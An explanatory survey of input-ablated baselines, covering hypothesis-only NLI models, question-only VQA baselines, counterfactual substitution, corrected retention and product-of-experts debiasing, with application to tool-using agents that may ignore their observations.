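# Detecting agents that ignore their own observations using input-ablated baselines

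## What an input-ablated baseline measures

An input-ablated baseline is the score an AI system reaches after an evaluator removes or replaces part of its input. Researchers use such baselines to test whether a system relies on what it observes. If a model answers questions about photographs almost as well without the photographs, then either the answers can be guessed from the questions or the model makes little use of the photographs, and its high score on the full test is poor evidence that it can interpret images. The method was developed on text and image datasets. It now matters for agents, which take a series of actions through tools, because an agent can reach the right result without consulting the information it should have used.

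*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must refund a duplicate charge and then notify the customer. Before issuing the refund, the agent should find the charge, confirm that it duplicates another one and check that the refund conditions hold. But it could skip these checks, call the right tool with the right amount and get a success message, and the account would look the same afterwards. Even if a log shows that the agent opened the record, the agent may not have used what it found there. Lin and colleagues point out that a log records what information was available and what the agent did, neither of which establishes what the model relied on internally.

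An outsider can learn more by changing the agent's input. They can run the same request again with a record in which the two charges belong to separate orders, and see whether the agent still issues the refund.

The evidence is the part of the input that the decision should depend on. In this example it is the charge record, and in other tasks it could be a photograph, a sensor reading or a document. The prior is what the system would answer or do without the evidence, based on its training and the rest of the input. Here the rest of the input includes the customer's complaint about paying twice, which already makes a refund likely. The blind score is the system's score without the evidence, and the sighted score is its score with it.

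### Three questions, and the experiments that answer them

An evaluator who removes an agent's observation record may want to know whether anyone could do the task without it, whether this agent's behaviour changes when the record changes, or whether the behaviour changes in the right direction. These questions can have different answers and need different experiments.

To examine the task itself, evaluators usually train a new model that never receives the evidence and test it under the same restriction. This is called a retrained baseline. Suppose a model trained only on customers' messages picks the correct refund decision nine times in ten. The messages alone are then usually enough to predict the decision, perhaps because people who really paid twice write differently, so a high score on this task cannot show that an agent reads the records. A pattern like this, which predicts the right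 answer without the reasoning or perception that the task's designers had in mind, is called a shortcut. The best-known retrained baselines are hypothesis-only models, which see only the second of two sentences and judge whether it follows from the first. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) add in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of weaknesses in such language datasets, that an above-chance score without the evidence suggests a shortcut but doesn't identify it.

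A retrained baseline that succeeds on partial input proves that a cue exists, but it doesn't show whether any other model follows that cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, measured both things on the same datasets. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, question-only training produced a score as high as 98.5%. Yet ordinary models, which saw both question and passage, mostly did not rely on the shortcut: they gave up their original answer in 97.6% to 99.5% of cases when the researchers swapped in a passage from another example. On a language-inference dataset, ordinary models relied on the shortcut to a considerable extent.

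Statisticians call a version of this problem the Rashomon effect, in which two models can predict equally well while relying on different variables. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, therefore compute the range from the least to the most that a model in a given class can rely on a variable while still predicting nearly as well as a reference model. A single retrained model is only one of the models this range covers.

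A low blind score can also mislead. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset that hides the correct label in a pair of code words, one in each half of the input. There are nine pairs, three for each label, and neither word identifies the label by itself. A model that sees only half the input therefore scores at chance, while one that sees both halves can use the code words to get every label right without understanding either text. So a blind score at chance shows at most that the missing half was necessary, and a model may still use that half in a way nobody intended.

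To study a particular agent, the evaluator has to test that same agent. Test-time ablation does this by running the existing model with the evidence removed or replaced and everything else unchanged. Keeping everything else unchanged takes some care with agents. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) holds the prompt, tool interface, permitted actions, interaction budget and decoding procedure fixed, and alters only the observation returned after a tool call, so differences in performance come from the change in evidence.

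A change in behaviour is not yet a correct change. Testing for that requires counterfactual substitution, which replaces the evidence with a plausible alternative that calls for a different answer or action. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, took photographs containing some object, replaced the object with an unrelated one, and asked whether the original object was present. The right answer was now always no. Six models still said yes in 27% to 63% of cases. They had said yes at least 93% of the time on unaltered photographs from the same benchmark, so the swap did move them, and in the right direction, but often not far enough. (An image generator made the edits, and any botched edit would inflate the figures.)

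The correct response to an altered record depends on what else the agent has seen. If the altered record is the only source, the agent should follow it. If another record contradicts it in time, the agent should notice. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted false tool results in simulated airline and retail tasks. In 44 runs, the agent acted on the false information and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 runs and afterwards in the other 27, so only the 17 support the claim that the agent ignored evidence already in view.

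### The value of an observation and an agent's dependence on it

Two quantities make the difference between the task and the agent exact. Write $x$ for the evidence, $c$ for the rest of the input, $U$ for the score, and $\pi$ for a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action given what the agent has observed. The value of the observation is the best achievable score with it minus the best achievable score without it:

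$$\text{Value} = \max_{\pi(a \mid c,\,x)} \mathbb{E}[U] \; - \; \max_{\pi(a \mid c)} \mathbb{E}[U]$$

The idea of a value of information goes back to Ronald Howard in 1966. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) states it in causal terms. A decision problem is drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each observation to the decision, and an observation is material if deleting its arrow lowers the best attainable utility. The utilities with and without the arrow are both maxima over every possible policy, not scores of an actual agent, so retrained baselines can only approximate them. Training may miss a better blind strategy, in which case the blind score understates what the task allows without the observation.

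An agent's dependence is the average distance between its action distributions under different observations:

$$\text{Dependence}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x,\,x'}\big[\, d\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c, x),\ \pi(\cdot \mid c, x')\big) \big]$$

A convenient choice for $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. It runs from 0, when the agent acts identically under both records, to 1, when the actions do not overlap. Everitt and colleagues have a yes-or-no version, in which a policy responds to a variable if at least one intervention on it changes the decision. The average of $d$ also reflects how often the agent's behavior changes and by how much.

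Suppose six in ten refund requests concern a real duplicate, and the agent earns a point for each correct decision. If the agent can't see the record and the messages give no clues, its best policy is to refund everybody, which scores 0.6. With the record, it can score 1, so the value of the record is 0.4. An agent that refunds everybody even when it has the record has a dependence of 0, despite the record's value. An agent that reads every record and always takes the wrong action scores 0, but its dependence is 1, the maximum, over pairs of records that require different actions. Dependence doesn't show whether the agent's actions change in the right direction, so that needs a separate test.

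An agent can also depend on an input that has no value. This happens most easily when inputs are redundant. If the agent also receives a bank statement with the same facts, the charge record has no value, because a perfect policy would do just as well without it. An agent that reads only the charge record still depends on it completely. Agents can also depend on irrelevant inputs. In a university-admissions example from Everitt and colleagues, a student's gender adds nothing to the prediction of grades, so a best policy has no need to respond to it, but a poorly trained predictor may respond anyway.

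*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports a result close to value without dependence. Coding agents found the solution to their task in terminal output but did not use it. A language model judged the agent's reasoning and actions over the three turns after each discovery. On SWE-Bench, a set of software-repair tasks, it found no acknowledgement of the solution in more than 96% of these cases for both models in the study. This lack of acknowledgement is only indirect evidence that the agents' behavior did not depend on the solution. Measuring dependence in the strict sense would require rerunning the same tasks without the solution and comparing what the agents do.

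### Ways to remove the evidence

An input can be removed in several ways. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reviewed 26 methods that explain a model's output by taking inputs away. These methods set inputs to zero or to default values, blurred them, sampled replacements from other examples, generated replacements with a second model, or trained separate models for each subset of inputs. Each choice leaves something different in place, and the scores can differ a great deal.

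Deletion removes the evidence entirely and keeps the rest of the input, but the result may have a form that never appeared in the model's training. Elazar and colleagues object to deletion at test time because an evaluator cannot tell whether the output reflects the model's use of the evidence or its reaction to a strange input. With agents, deletion can also change all later observations, because an agent that gets no record back may treat this as an error and query again or look elsewhere.

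Blanking keeps the input slot but removes its content, leaving a gray canvas for an image or an empty string for a document. The prompt keeps its format and still implies that there is something to look at. The result also depends on how much is blanked. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, Lan and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.96 normally, 0.50 with no image, and 0.81 with three quarters of the image blacked out. They also blacked out only the object in question in photographs where the correct answer had been yes. The model still said yes in 90% of cases when the mask followed the object's outline, and in 74% when it covered a whole rectangle around the object. The exact mask left the silhouette and the scene intact, which can make the object easy to guess, as with a black shape on a desk in front of a keyboard.

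Shuffling gives each example the evidence of another. This breaks only the link between each record and its own case. The records are still real, and their distribution across the whole test is unchanged. Fisher and colleagues base their measure of reliance on this operation. They divide the model's expected loss with the variable switched by its ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the loss doubles. A ratio below 1 can occur when a model has the relationship backwards.

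Shuffling creates combinations that could never occur, such as one customer's complaint beside another customer's charges. Covert and colleagues argue for sampling replacements that fit the rest of the input, the only approach they find consistent with the standard axioms of probability. A random swap may also fail to change the right answer. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped examples by hand for each of their datasets and found that the answer changed as expected in 92% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset. They dropped another dataset, built from image captions, because the figure there was 70%. So many captions mention a man or a woman that two unrelated ones can seem to describe the same person. A swap can also be too easy a test, because a model that only checks whether the two texts share words would pass.

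These operations can rank models differently. In a test of possessive words, *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.703 with no image, 0.633 with an empty one and 0.266 with an unrelated one. Llama-4-Scout's scores rose across the same conditions, from 0.391 to 0.422 to 0.484. An unrelated image misleads a model that uses it, so GPT-4o's low score with one suggests that it was using the image. Deleting the image alone would not have revealed this drop.

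Counterfactual substitution changes a single fact and leaves everything else alone, so the evidence still fits the case. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) does this with plots of labelled points. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is at (−1, −1) in the first image and (6, −1) in the second. The wording of the question is the same for both. The model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both members correctly. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer must answer both the same way, so it scores exactly zero and no correction for guessing is necessary. The method is laborious because somebody has to build each pair and make sure that the altered fact decides the answer.

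### How much of the score survives

Most benchmarks have no such pairs, and evaluators fall back on comparing the blind score with the sighted one. The obvious summary is naive retention, the blind score divided by the sighted score. It gives the model credit for lucky guesses. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its score is then

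$$s = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

The same holds for the blind score $b$. Divide the share that the model knows blind by the share that it knows sighted, and the factor $1-c$ cancels:

$$\text{corrected retention} = \frac{b-c}{s-c}$$

With four options per question, chance is 25%. A model that scores 40% blind and 70% sighted has a naive retention of 40/70, or 57%, which suggests it hardly needed the evidence. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a corrected retention of 15/45, or 33%. Under the guessing model, it knew 20% of the answers blind and 60% sighted.

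Ye and colleagues use this formula to audit how much standard visual benchmarks depend on their images. They test Qwen2.5-VL-3B before any further training of their own.

| Benchmark | Sighted | Blind | Chance | Naive retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMVP | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
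| HallusionBench, chance set to 0 | 0.598 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| HallusionBench, chance set to 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.79 | −0.26 |

BLINK and MathVerse look similar before the correction for chance but quite different after it. Most of the blind score on BLINK was guessing, while on MathVerse the model kept about two thirds of its above-chance performance without the diagrams. The conclusion from the HallusionBench rows depends on the chance level. The questions are yes-or-no, which suggests 0.5, but a model that writes free text can also fail to give either answer, so chance could be lower, and the two chance levels lead to opposite conclusions.

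The ratio is unstable when the sighted score is close to chance. In the same audit, another model, InternVL3-9B, beat chance by only 0.026 on one pool of multiple-choice questions, and its corrected retention was −2.4, with a 95% interval from about −18 to 6.5. If the sighted score is at or below chance, the ratio is undefined. The ratio also depends on the choice of ablation. Qwen3-VL-32B's POPE scores, with chance at 0.5, give a corrected retention of zero when the image is deleted and 67% when three quarters of it is blacked out.

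Retention also compares total scores, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose an agent decides 100 refund requests, and reading the record corrects ten of its decisions but makes ten others wrong. The blind and sighted scores are then equal and retention is 100%, but counting the decisions that changed would show that the record affected 20 of them.

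## Natural language inference without the premise

Hypothesis-only models come from natural language inference. In this task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and has to label the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if it makes it definitely false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise doesn't mention a stick.

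The premise is the evidence in this task. The hypothesis alone should not determine the label, because the same hypothesis can need a different label when the premise changes. The couch sentence would be an entailment if the premise were about two dogs sitting on a sofa. An exception is a hypothesis like "Paris is the capital of France", which is true whatever the premise, so some researchers exclude such facts from the task.

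### Ten datasets without their premises

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) removed the part of a neural network called InferSent that reads the premise, then trained it on the hypotheses of ten datasets. They compared its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label.

| Dataset | Origin of the sentence pairs | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
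|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote the hypotheses | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | people wrote the hypotheses | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | converted from another task | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | people judged ready-made pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | people judged ready-made pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | converted from another task | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1 | people judged ready-made pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
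| SICK | people judged ready-made pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | converted from another task | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPE | people judged ready-made pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |

These accuracies date from a time when the best system with access to both sentences scored 89.3% on SNLI, but the comparison between the two columns is still instructive. The blind score on ADD-1 is high only because one label covers 85% of the cases. On SNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, the blind classifier achieved twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

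The cues differed between datasets. SPR contains hypotheses about whether a participant in an event was sentient, and the classifier correctly judged that "Experts" were and "The campaign" was not. These judgments rely on knowledge about the world, which Poliak and colleagues regard as a legitimate part of understanding language, though it makes the premise unnecessary. In FN+, the cue was probably bad grammar. A program generated the hypotheses by replacing words in the premise, and poor replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences that did not follow from the original. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labeled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labeled as not entailed.

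### Where the give-away words came from

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,000 sentence pairs. Its builders showed crowdworkers a photo caption (the premise) and asked for three new sentences (the hypotheses), one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected that this task shaped the sentences crowdworkers wrote. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone, and it classified 67.0% of SNLI correctly. They called the patterns behind this score "annotation artifacts".

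The patterns look like shortcuts workers took to finish quickly. To write something true, workers made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". To write something possibly true, they added details, using adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives, and reasons beginning with "because". To write something false, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that the people in the picture were sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Many contradictions mention cats, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Length is also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

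Some of these cues predict the label almost perfectly. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (*HypoNLI*, 2020) found that 99.7% of SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. A classifier that saw only short word patterns of this kind scored 64.4%.

The two-dog example comes from the instructions given to the SNLI workers. Its entailed sentence uses the words "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number of dogs. Its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed workers to write their own sentences in the same way.

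Language models given the same assignment as the workers write hypotheses that are even easier to classify without the premise. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, sent the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b and had each write a new version of part of the dataset. A hypothesis-only classifier scored between 86% and 96% on the models' datasets, compared with 72% on the human one. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, mostly to contradict a caption about some other activity. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses also did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on human ones, so the two sets of cues overlap. These shortcuts therefore seem to come from the assignment rather than the workers' haste, although the models may also have copied from the example in the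 prompt.

The obvious remedy is to stop asking workers to write new sentences. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) used programs to find pairs of similar sentences in news text and Wikipedia, or to make them by machine translation, and paid workers only to choose the label. This produced about twice as many examples for the same money, but models trained on them generalized no better than models trained on worker-written sentences, and often worse. The new pairs also had their own shortcut, the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. In the news pairs, the two shared 47% of their distinct words when the label was entailment and 22% when it was contradiction, compared with 24% and 18% in worker-written pairs.

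### Labels that only both sentences reveal

A hypothesis-only model cannot detect a shortcut based on shared words, because it never sees the words in the premise. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* takes this blind spot to its limit with the code-word dataset described earlier. The construction starts with six code words. A, C and E go in front of premises, and B, D and F go in front of hypotheses. The label follows from the pair:

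| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Suppose a hypothesis-only model sees B. The premise could contain A, C or E, each of which gives a different label. If the nine pairs are equally common, each label still has a probability of one third. The same holds along every row for a model that sees only the premise. Either word alone provides zero bits of information about the label, while both together provide all $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

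If the dataset included ordinary SNLI sentences alongside the code words, a hypothesis-only model could still use "nobody" and "sleeping" to guess the label. The strictest version therefore contains only the nine pairs of code words.

Nobody builds a real dataset like this, but the paper found a milder case in SNLI. A classifier built on the language model BERT scored 70.10% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. That 4.5-point gain amounts to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". A person would not infer a contradiction from that noun alone, but the classifier had learned from the training captions that children in front of cameras tend to smile.

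Dataset builders still take a low blind score to mean that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that Gemma-3-27B's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, fell from 87.2 with the premise to 23.6 without it. Random guessing would score 33.3. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artifacts.

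Even the low score has a more ordinary explanation. A model without the premise may reasonably answer "neutral" nearly every time. If the three labels are equally common and F1 is averaged over them, always answering "neutral" scores 16.7, because F1 is zero on the other two labels. A score in the twenties can therefore come from a model that mostly answers "neutral." Finding out whether the hypotheses contain cues would require training a model on them, as Poliak and colleagues did.

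### Models that could ignore the premise

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a high blind score that ordinary models ignore the premise. Gururangan and colleagues nearly made this mistake. They divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their fastText classifier had labeled correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had labeled incorrectly. DIIN, the strongest full-input model they tested, scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts".

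The gap is consistent with that, but the 72.7% is evidence against it. The blind classifier, fastText, scores zero on the hard examples by definition, so DIIN must have used something that fastText did not use, most plausibly the premise. Hard examples may also be hard for other reasons, such as unusual wording or doubtful labels.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by counterfactual substitution. They trained two versions of RoBERTa on SNLI, one with premises and one without. The premise-free model scored 0.70 and the full model 0.91, so the corrected retention is about 64%. They then picked test examples that either the premise-free model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. One researcher rewrote each premise by hand so that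 the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis unchanged. The other labeled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the two agreed well.

In one example, the premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field, the hypothesis was that she was riding it in a desert, and the label was contradiction. The new premise put the girl on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. A model that uses only the hypothesis would still predict "contradiction".

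The full-input RoBERTa mostly followed the edits. It averaged 73% accuracy on 50 examples of each of the six possible label changes, while the word-counting model got 16%. On another 300 examples from a related task, which asks whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, RoBERTa scored about 75%, against 50% for guessing. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong blind baseline is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the full-input model ignores the premise.

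Their title overstates their results. RoBERTa scored 73% on the edited pairs, well below its 91% on the ordinary test set. It did best on pairs edited from contradiction to entailment (90%) and worst on pairs edited from neutral to entailment (42%). Perhaps wording typical of neutral hypotheses still biased it toward "neutral" after the new premise had supplied the missing detail.

Editing examples by hand limits a test to a few hundred of them. Elazar and colleagues avoided this limit by using the random swaps described earlier. For every example in the inference datasets that a model had labeled "entailment" or "contradiction", they tried five other premises. A model's attentiveness score is the share of swaps that change its answer. The test excludes neutral answers, which are usually still correct after a swap.

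When the premise was no longer related to the hypothesis, models changed their answer in 97% to 100% of cases on RTE, a small inference dataset. On MultiNLI they did so in only 47% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, so 18% to 53% of their answers stayed the same. MultiNLI also had the stronger artifacts, with hypothesis-only accuracy of up to 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. The SQuAD2.0 results showed that strong artifacts do not always have this effect.

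Both studies found that RoBERTa-base models use the premise most of the time and fall back on the hypothesis in a substantial minority of cases, though their conclusions seem to disagree and Elazar and colleagues describe theirs as the more nuanced one. The models had an attentiveness of 73% on MultiNLI and got 73% of the hand-edited SNLI examples right. The datasets and measures differ, so the match is partly luck.

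Attentiveness also depends on how a model learns the task. Given only instructions, GPT-3 changed its answer on 92.9% of the swapped MultiNLI pairs. When Elazar and colleagues added one solved example of each label to the prompt, the figure fell to 66.0%, and with three of each, to 62.0%, although accuracy on the normal test improved. They suggest that GPT-3 may have seen MultiNLI in training and memorized answers, which would help with the original pairs and hurt with the swapped ones.

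Large language models can also neglect the premise because they answer from what they learned in pre-training. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) paired hypotheses with random premises, so that "entailment" was never correct. Models gave that answer more often when the hypothesis was a statement they took to be true from their training text. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this bias resembles the hypothesis-only effect but comes from pre-training rather than from artifacts in a labeled dataset. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the dataset would therefore not detect it, and could score at chance while the model under test still answers from memory.

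### Training against a hypothesis-only model

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the examples a blind classifier gets right from a dataset creates new artifacts. If all contradictions containing "no" are deleted, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. Liu and colleagues tried a version of this on SNLI, removing about a third of the training examples because they contained strong patterns, and then trained ESIM, an older inference network. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9% on test examples whose patterns pointed to the wrong label, but fell from 97.6% to 92.1% on those whose patterns pointed to the right label. Overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

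Product-of-experts training keeps all the examples and changes how much the model learns from each. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a model on the shortcut alone, which for language inference can be a hypothesis-only model, and freeze it. Then they train the main model on the full input, but compute its error from the combined prediction of the two. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the main model gives to label $y$, and $b(y)$ is the blind model's, the combination is

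$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,b(y)}{\sum_k p(k)\,b(k)}.$$

After training they discard the blind model and use the main model alone.

For a hypothesis beginning with "Nobody", the blind model might give contradiction a probability of 0.9 and each other label 0.05. Early in training, the main model gives each label a probability of one third, so the combined prediction is the same as the blind model's. The training step raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to $1-\hat{p}(y)$. If the correct label is contradiction, the push is 0.1, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training, so the main model learns little from an example that the blind model already gets right. If the premise makes the correct label entailment, the push is 0.95, so examples with misleading hypotheses dominate the training.

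Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used the same combination but trained both models at once. The accuracies are again historical. On the hard part of SNLI, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.2%, but on the full test set it fell by 0.4 points. InferSent's accuracy changed more, rising from 68.9% to 73.7% on the hard part and falling from 84.2% to 80.4% on the full test set. Some loss on the full test set is expected because the suppressed cues do predict its labels.

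Training against a blind model protects only against shortcuts that the blind model can learn. HANS tests whether models answer "entailment" whenever the two sentences share their words. BERT's accuracy on HANS was 60.4% after training against a hypothesis-only model, slightly below the 61.9% from ordinary training. Accuracy rose to 66.3% when Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead trained BERT against a model that used word overlap and sentence structure.

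Multiplying the predictions also assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding two tokens to each hypothesis. The first usually matched the label, and the second indicated whether the first was random. The main model learned to cancel out the blind model in the random cases, and it assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label indicated by the first token, compared with 33% for an unbiased model. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the blind model's predictions brought the figure to 34.5%.

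Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, applied a method called product-of-experts training to ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter language model, on SNLI. Accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, and the share of test examples on which the model agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. On 150 examples with both a negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples that could be due to chance.

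Despite the title, the method does not multiply two predictions. It gives each training example the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{(\text{blind model's highest probability})^{1.5} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and rescales the weights by their average. Clark and colleagues had used a similar reweighting as a point of comparison for their own method. An important difference is that they reduced the weight only as far as the blind model favored the correct label. Mathew's formula reduces it whenever the blind model is confident, so it also plays down the examples in which a confident guess from the hypothesis is wrong, and these are the ones that best teach a model to read the premise. The reported weights do not fit the formula either. With blind confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, it makes the larger weight 3.7 times the smaller, but the paper lists 2.74 and 0.27, a factor of ten.

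The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. A model that labeled every example correctly would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model was right. Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.80% in the results table. If 45.80% is correct, the new training brought agreement close to that of a perfect model. If 57.7% is correct, agreement was already below that level before the new training, so a further fall is not evidence that the model came to rely less on the hypothesis.

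## Visual questions answered without the image

In visual question answering, a system answers a question about a picture. Researchers tested this task without the picture three years before the hypothesis-only studies of 2018. Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) collected about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs for *VQA*. They told the workers who wrote the questions to stump an imaginary smart robot, and to ask only things that nobody could answer without the picture.

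People could answer some of the questions without the image. Those who saw only the question scored 40.8% overall and 67.6% on yes-or-no questions, while those who also saw the picture scored 83.3% overall. Some answers were common enough to guess. "Yes" made up 59% of the answers to yes-or-no questions, and "2" made up 26% of the numerical answers.

A model trained on the dataset can learn these frequencies. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) trained one on the questions alone, and it scored 48.2%, while the best model in their comparison that also used the images scored 60.4%. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, because the workers who wrote the questions could see the picture and mostly asked about things in it.

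### Paired pictures and shifted answers

Goyal and colleagues repaired the dataset by looking for a second picture for each question, one with a different answer. They showed workers the question, its original answer and 24 pictures similar to the original. The workers chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. The enlarged dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million picture-question pairs.

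| Accuracy (%) | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the pairs | Trained and tested on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| Best sighted model | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

The pairs lowered the question-only score by only about five points, partly because each answer was scored separately. A blind model has to give the same answer for both pictures, so it gets at least one wrong but can still get credit for the other. On yes-or-no questions with perfect pairs, it would score 50%. (Ye and colleagues' paired plots avoid this by giving credit only when both answers are right.) The pairing was also incomplete. Workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions (few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow, for example), and for about 9% of the questions the new picture had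 the same answer as the old one.

Sighted models trained on the original data did worse on the pairs, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that these models had learned to rely on the wording of the questions. The new pictures may also have been harder, because workers chose them from similar-looking images. The last column of the table is better evidence that seeing the image helps on the pairs. After training on the paired data, which was about twice as large, the sighted model regained 4.9 of the 6.1 points it had lost, while the question-only model regained 1.6 of its 6.8.

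Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, kept the existing questions and changed which ones went into training. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. *MUTANT* (2020) counts 65 types of opening, such as "how many" and "what color". In the first version of VQA-CP, the reshuffled dataset, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A model that has learned to say "tennis" without looking will be wrong on the test, and all the existing models that Agrawal and colleagues tested did significantly worse on VQA-CP than on the original split.

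VQA-CP makes the prior misleading but doesn't remove it. "Skiing" is still a good blind guess for anyone who knows which answers are common in the test set, and a model could gain by avoiding answers that were common in training. So a low question-only score on VQA-CP means that the training prior doesn't carry over to the test, but the test questions may still be easy to answer without their pictures.

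### Training on the test set

To find out whether the test questions have patterns of their own, evaluators need a model that has learned from those questions. Most recent benchmarks provide no training data for such a question-only model, so evaluators usually give the questions to an existing language model without the images. This measures what that model already knows, but not what another model could learn. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers test for such patterns before they release a benchmark.

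Brown and colleagues use a form of cross-validation. They split the test questions at random into five parts, fine-tune the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and correct answers of four parts, and have it answer the fifth. After five rounds, every question has an answer from a model that did not train on it. A question's bias score is the probability that this model assigned to the correct option or, for numerical answers, a measure of how close the model came. They average the bias scores over the benchmark and subtract the same model's score before fine-tuning. The difference measures what the model learned from the other test questions rather than what it already knew.

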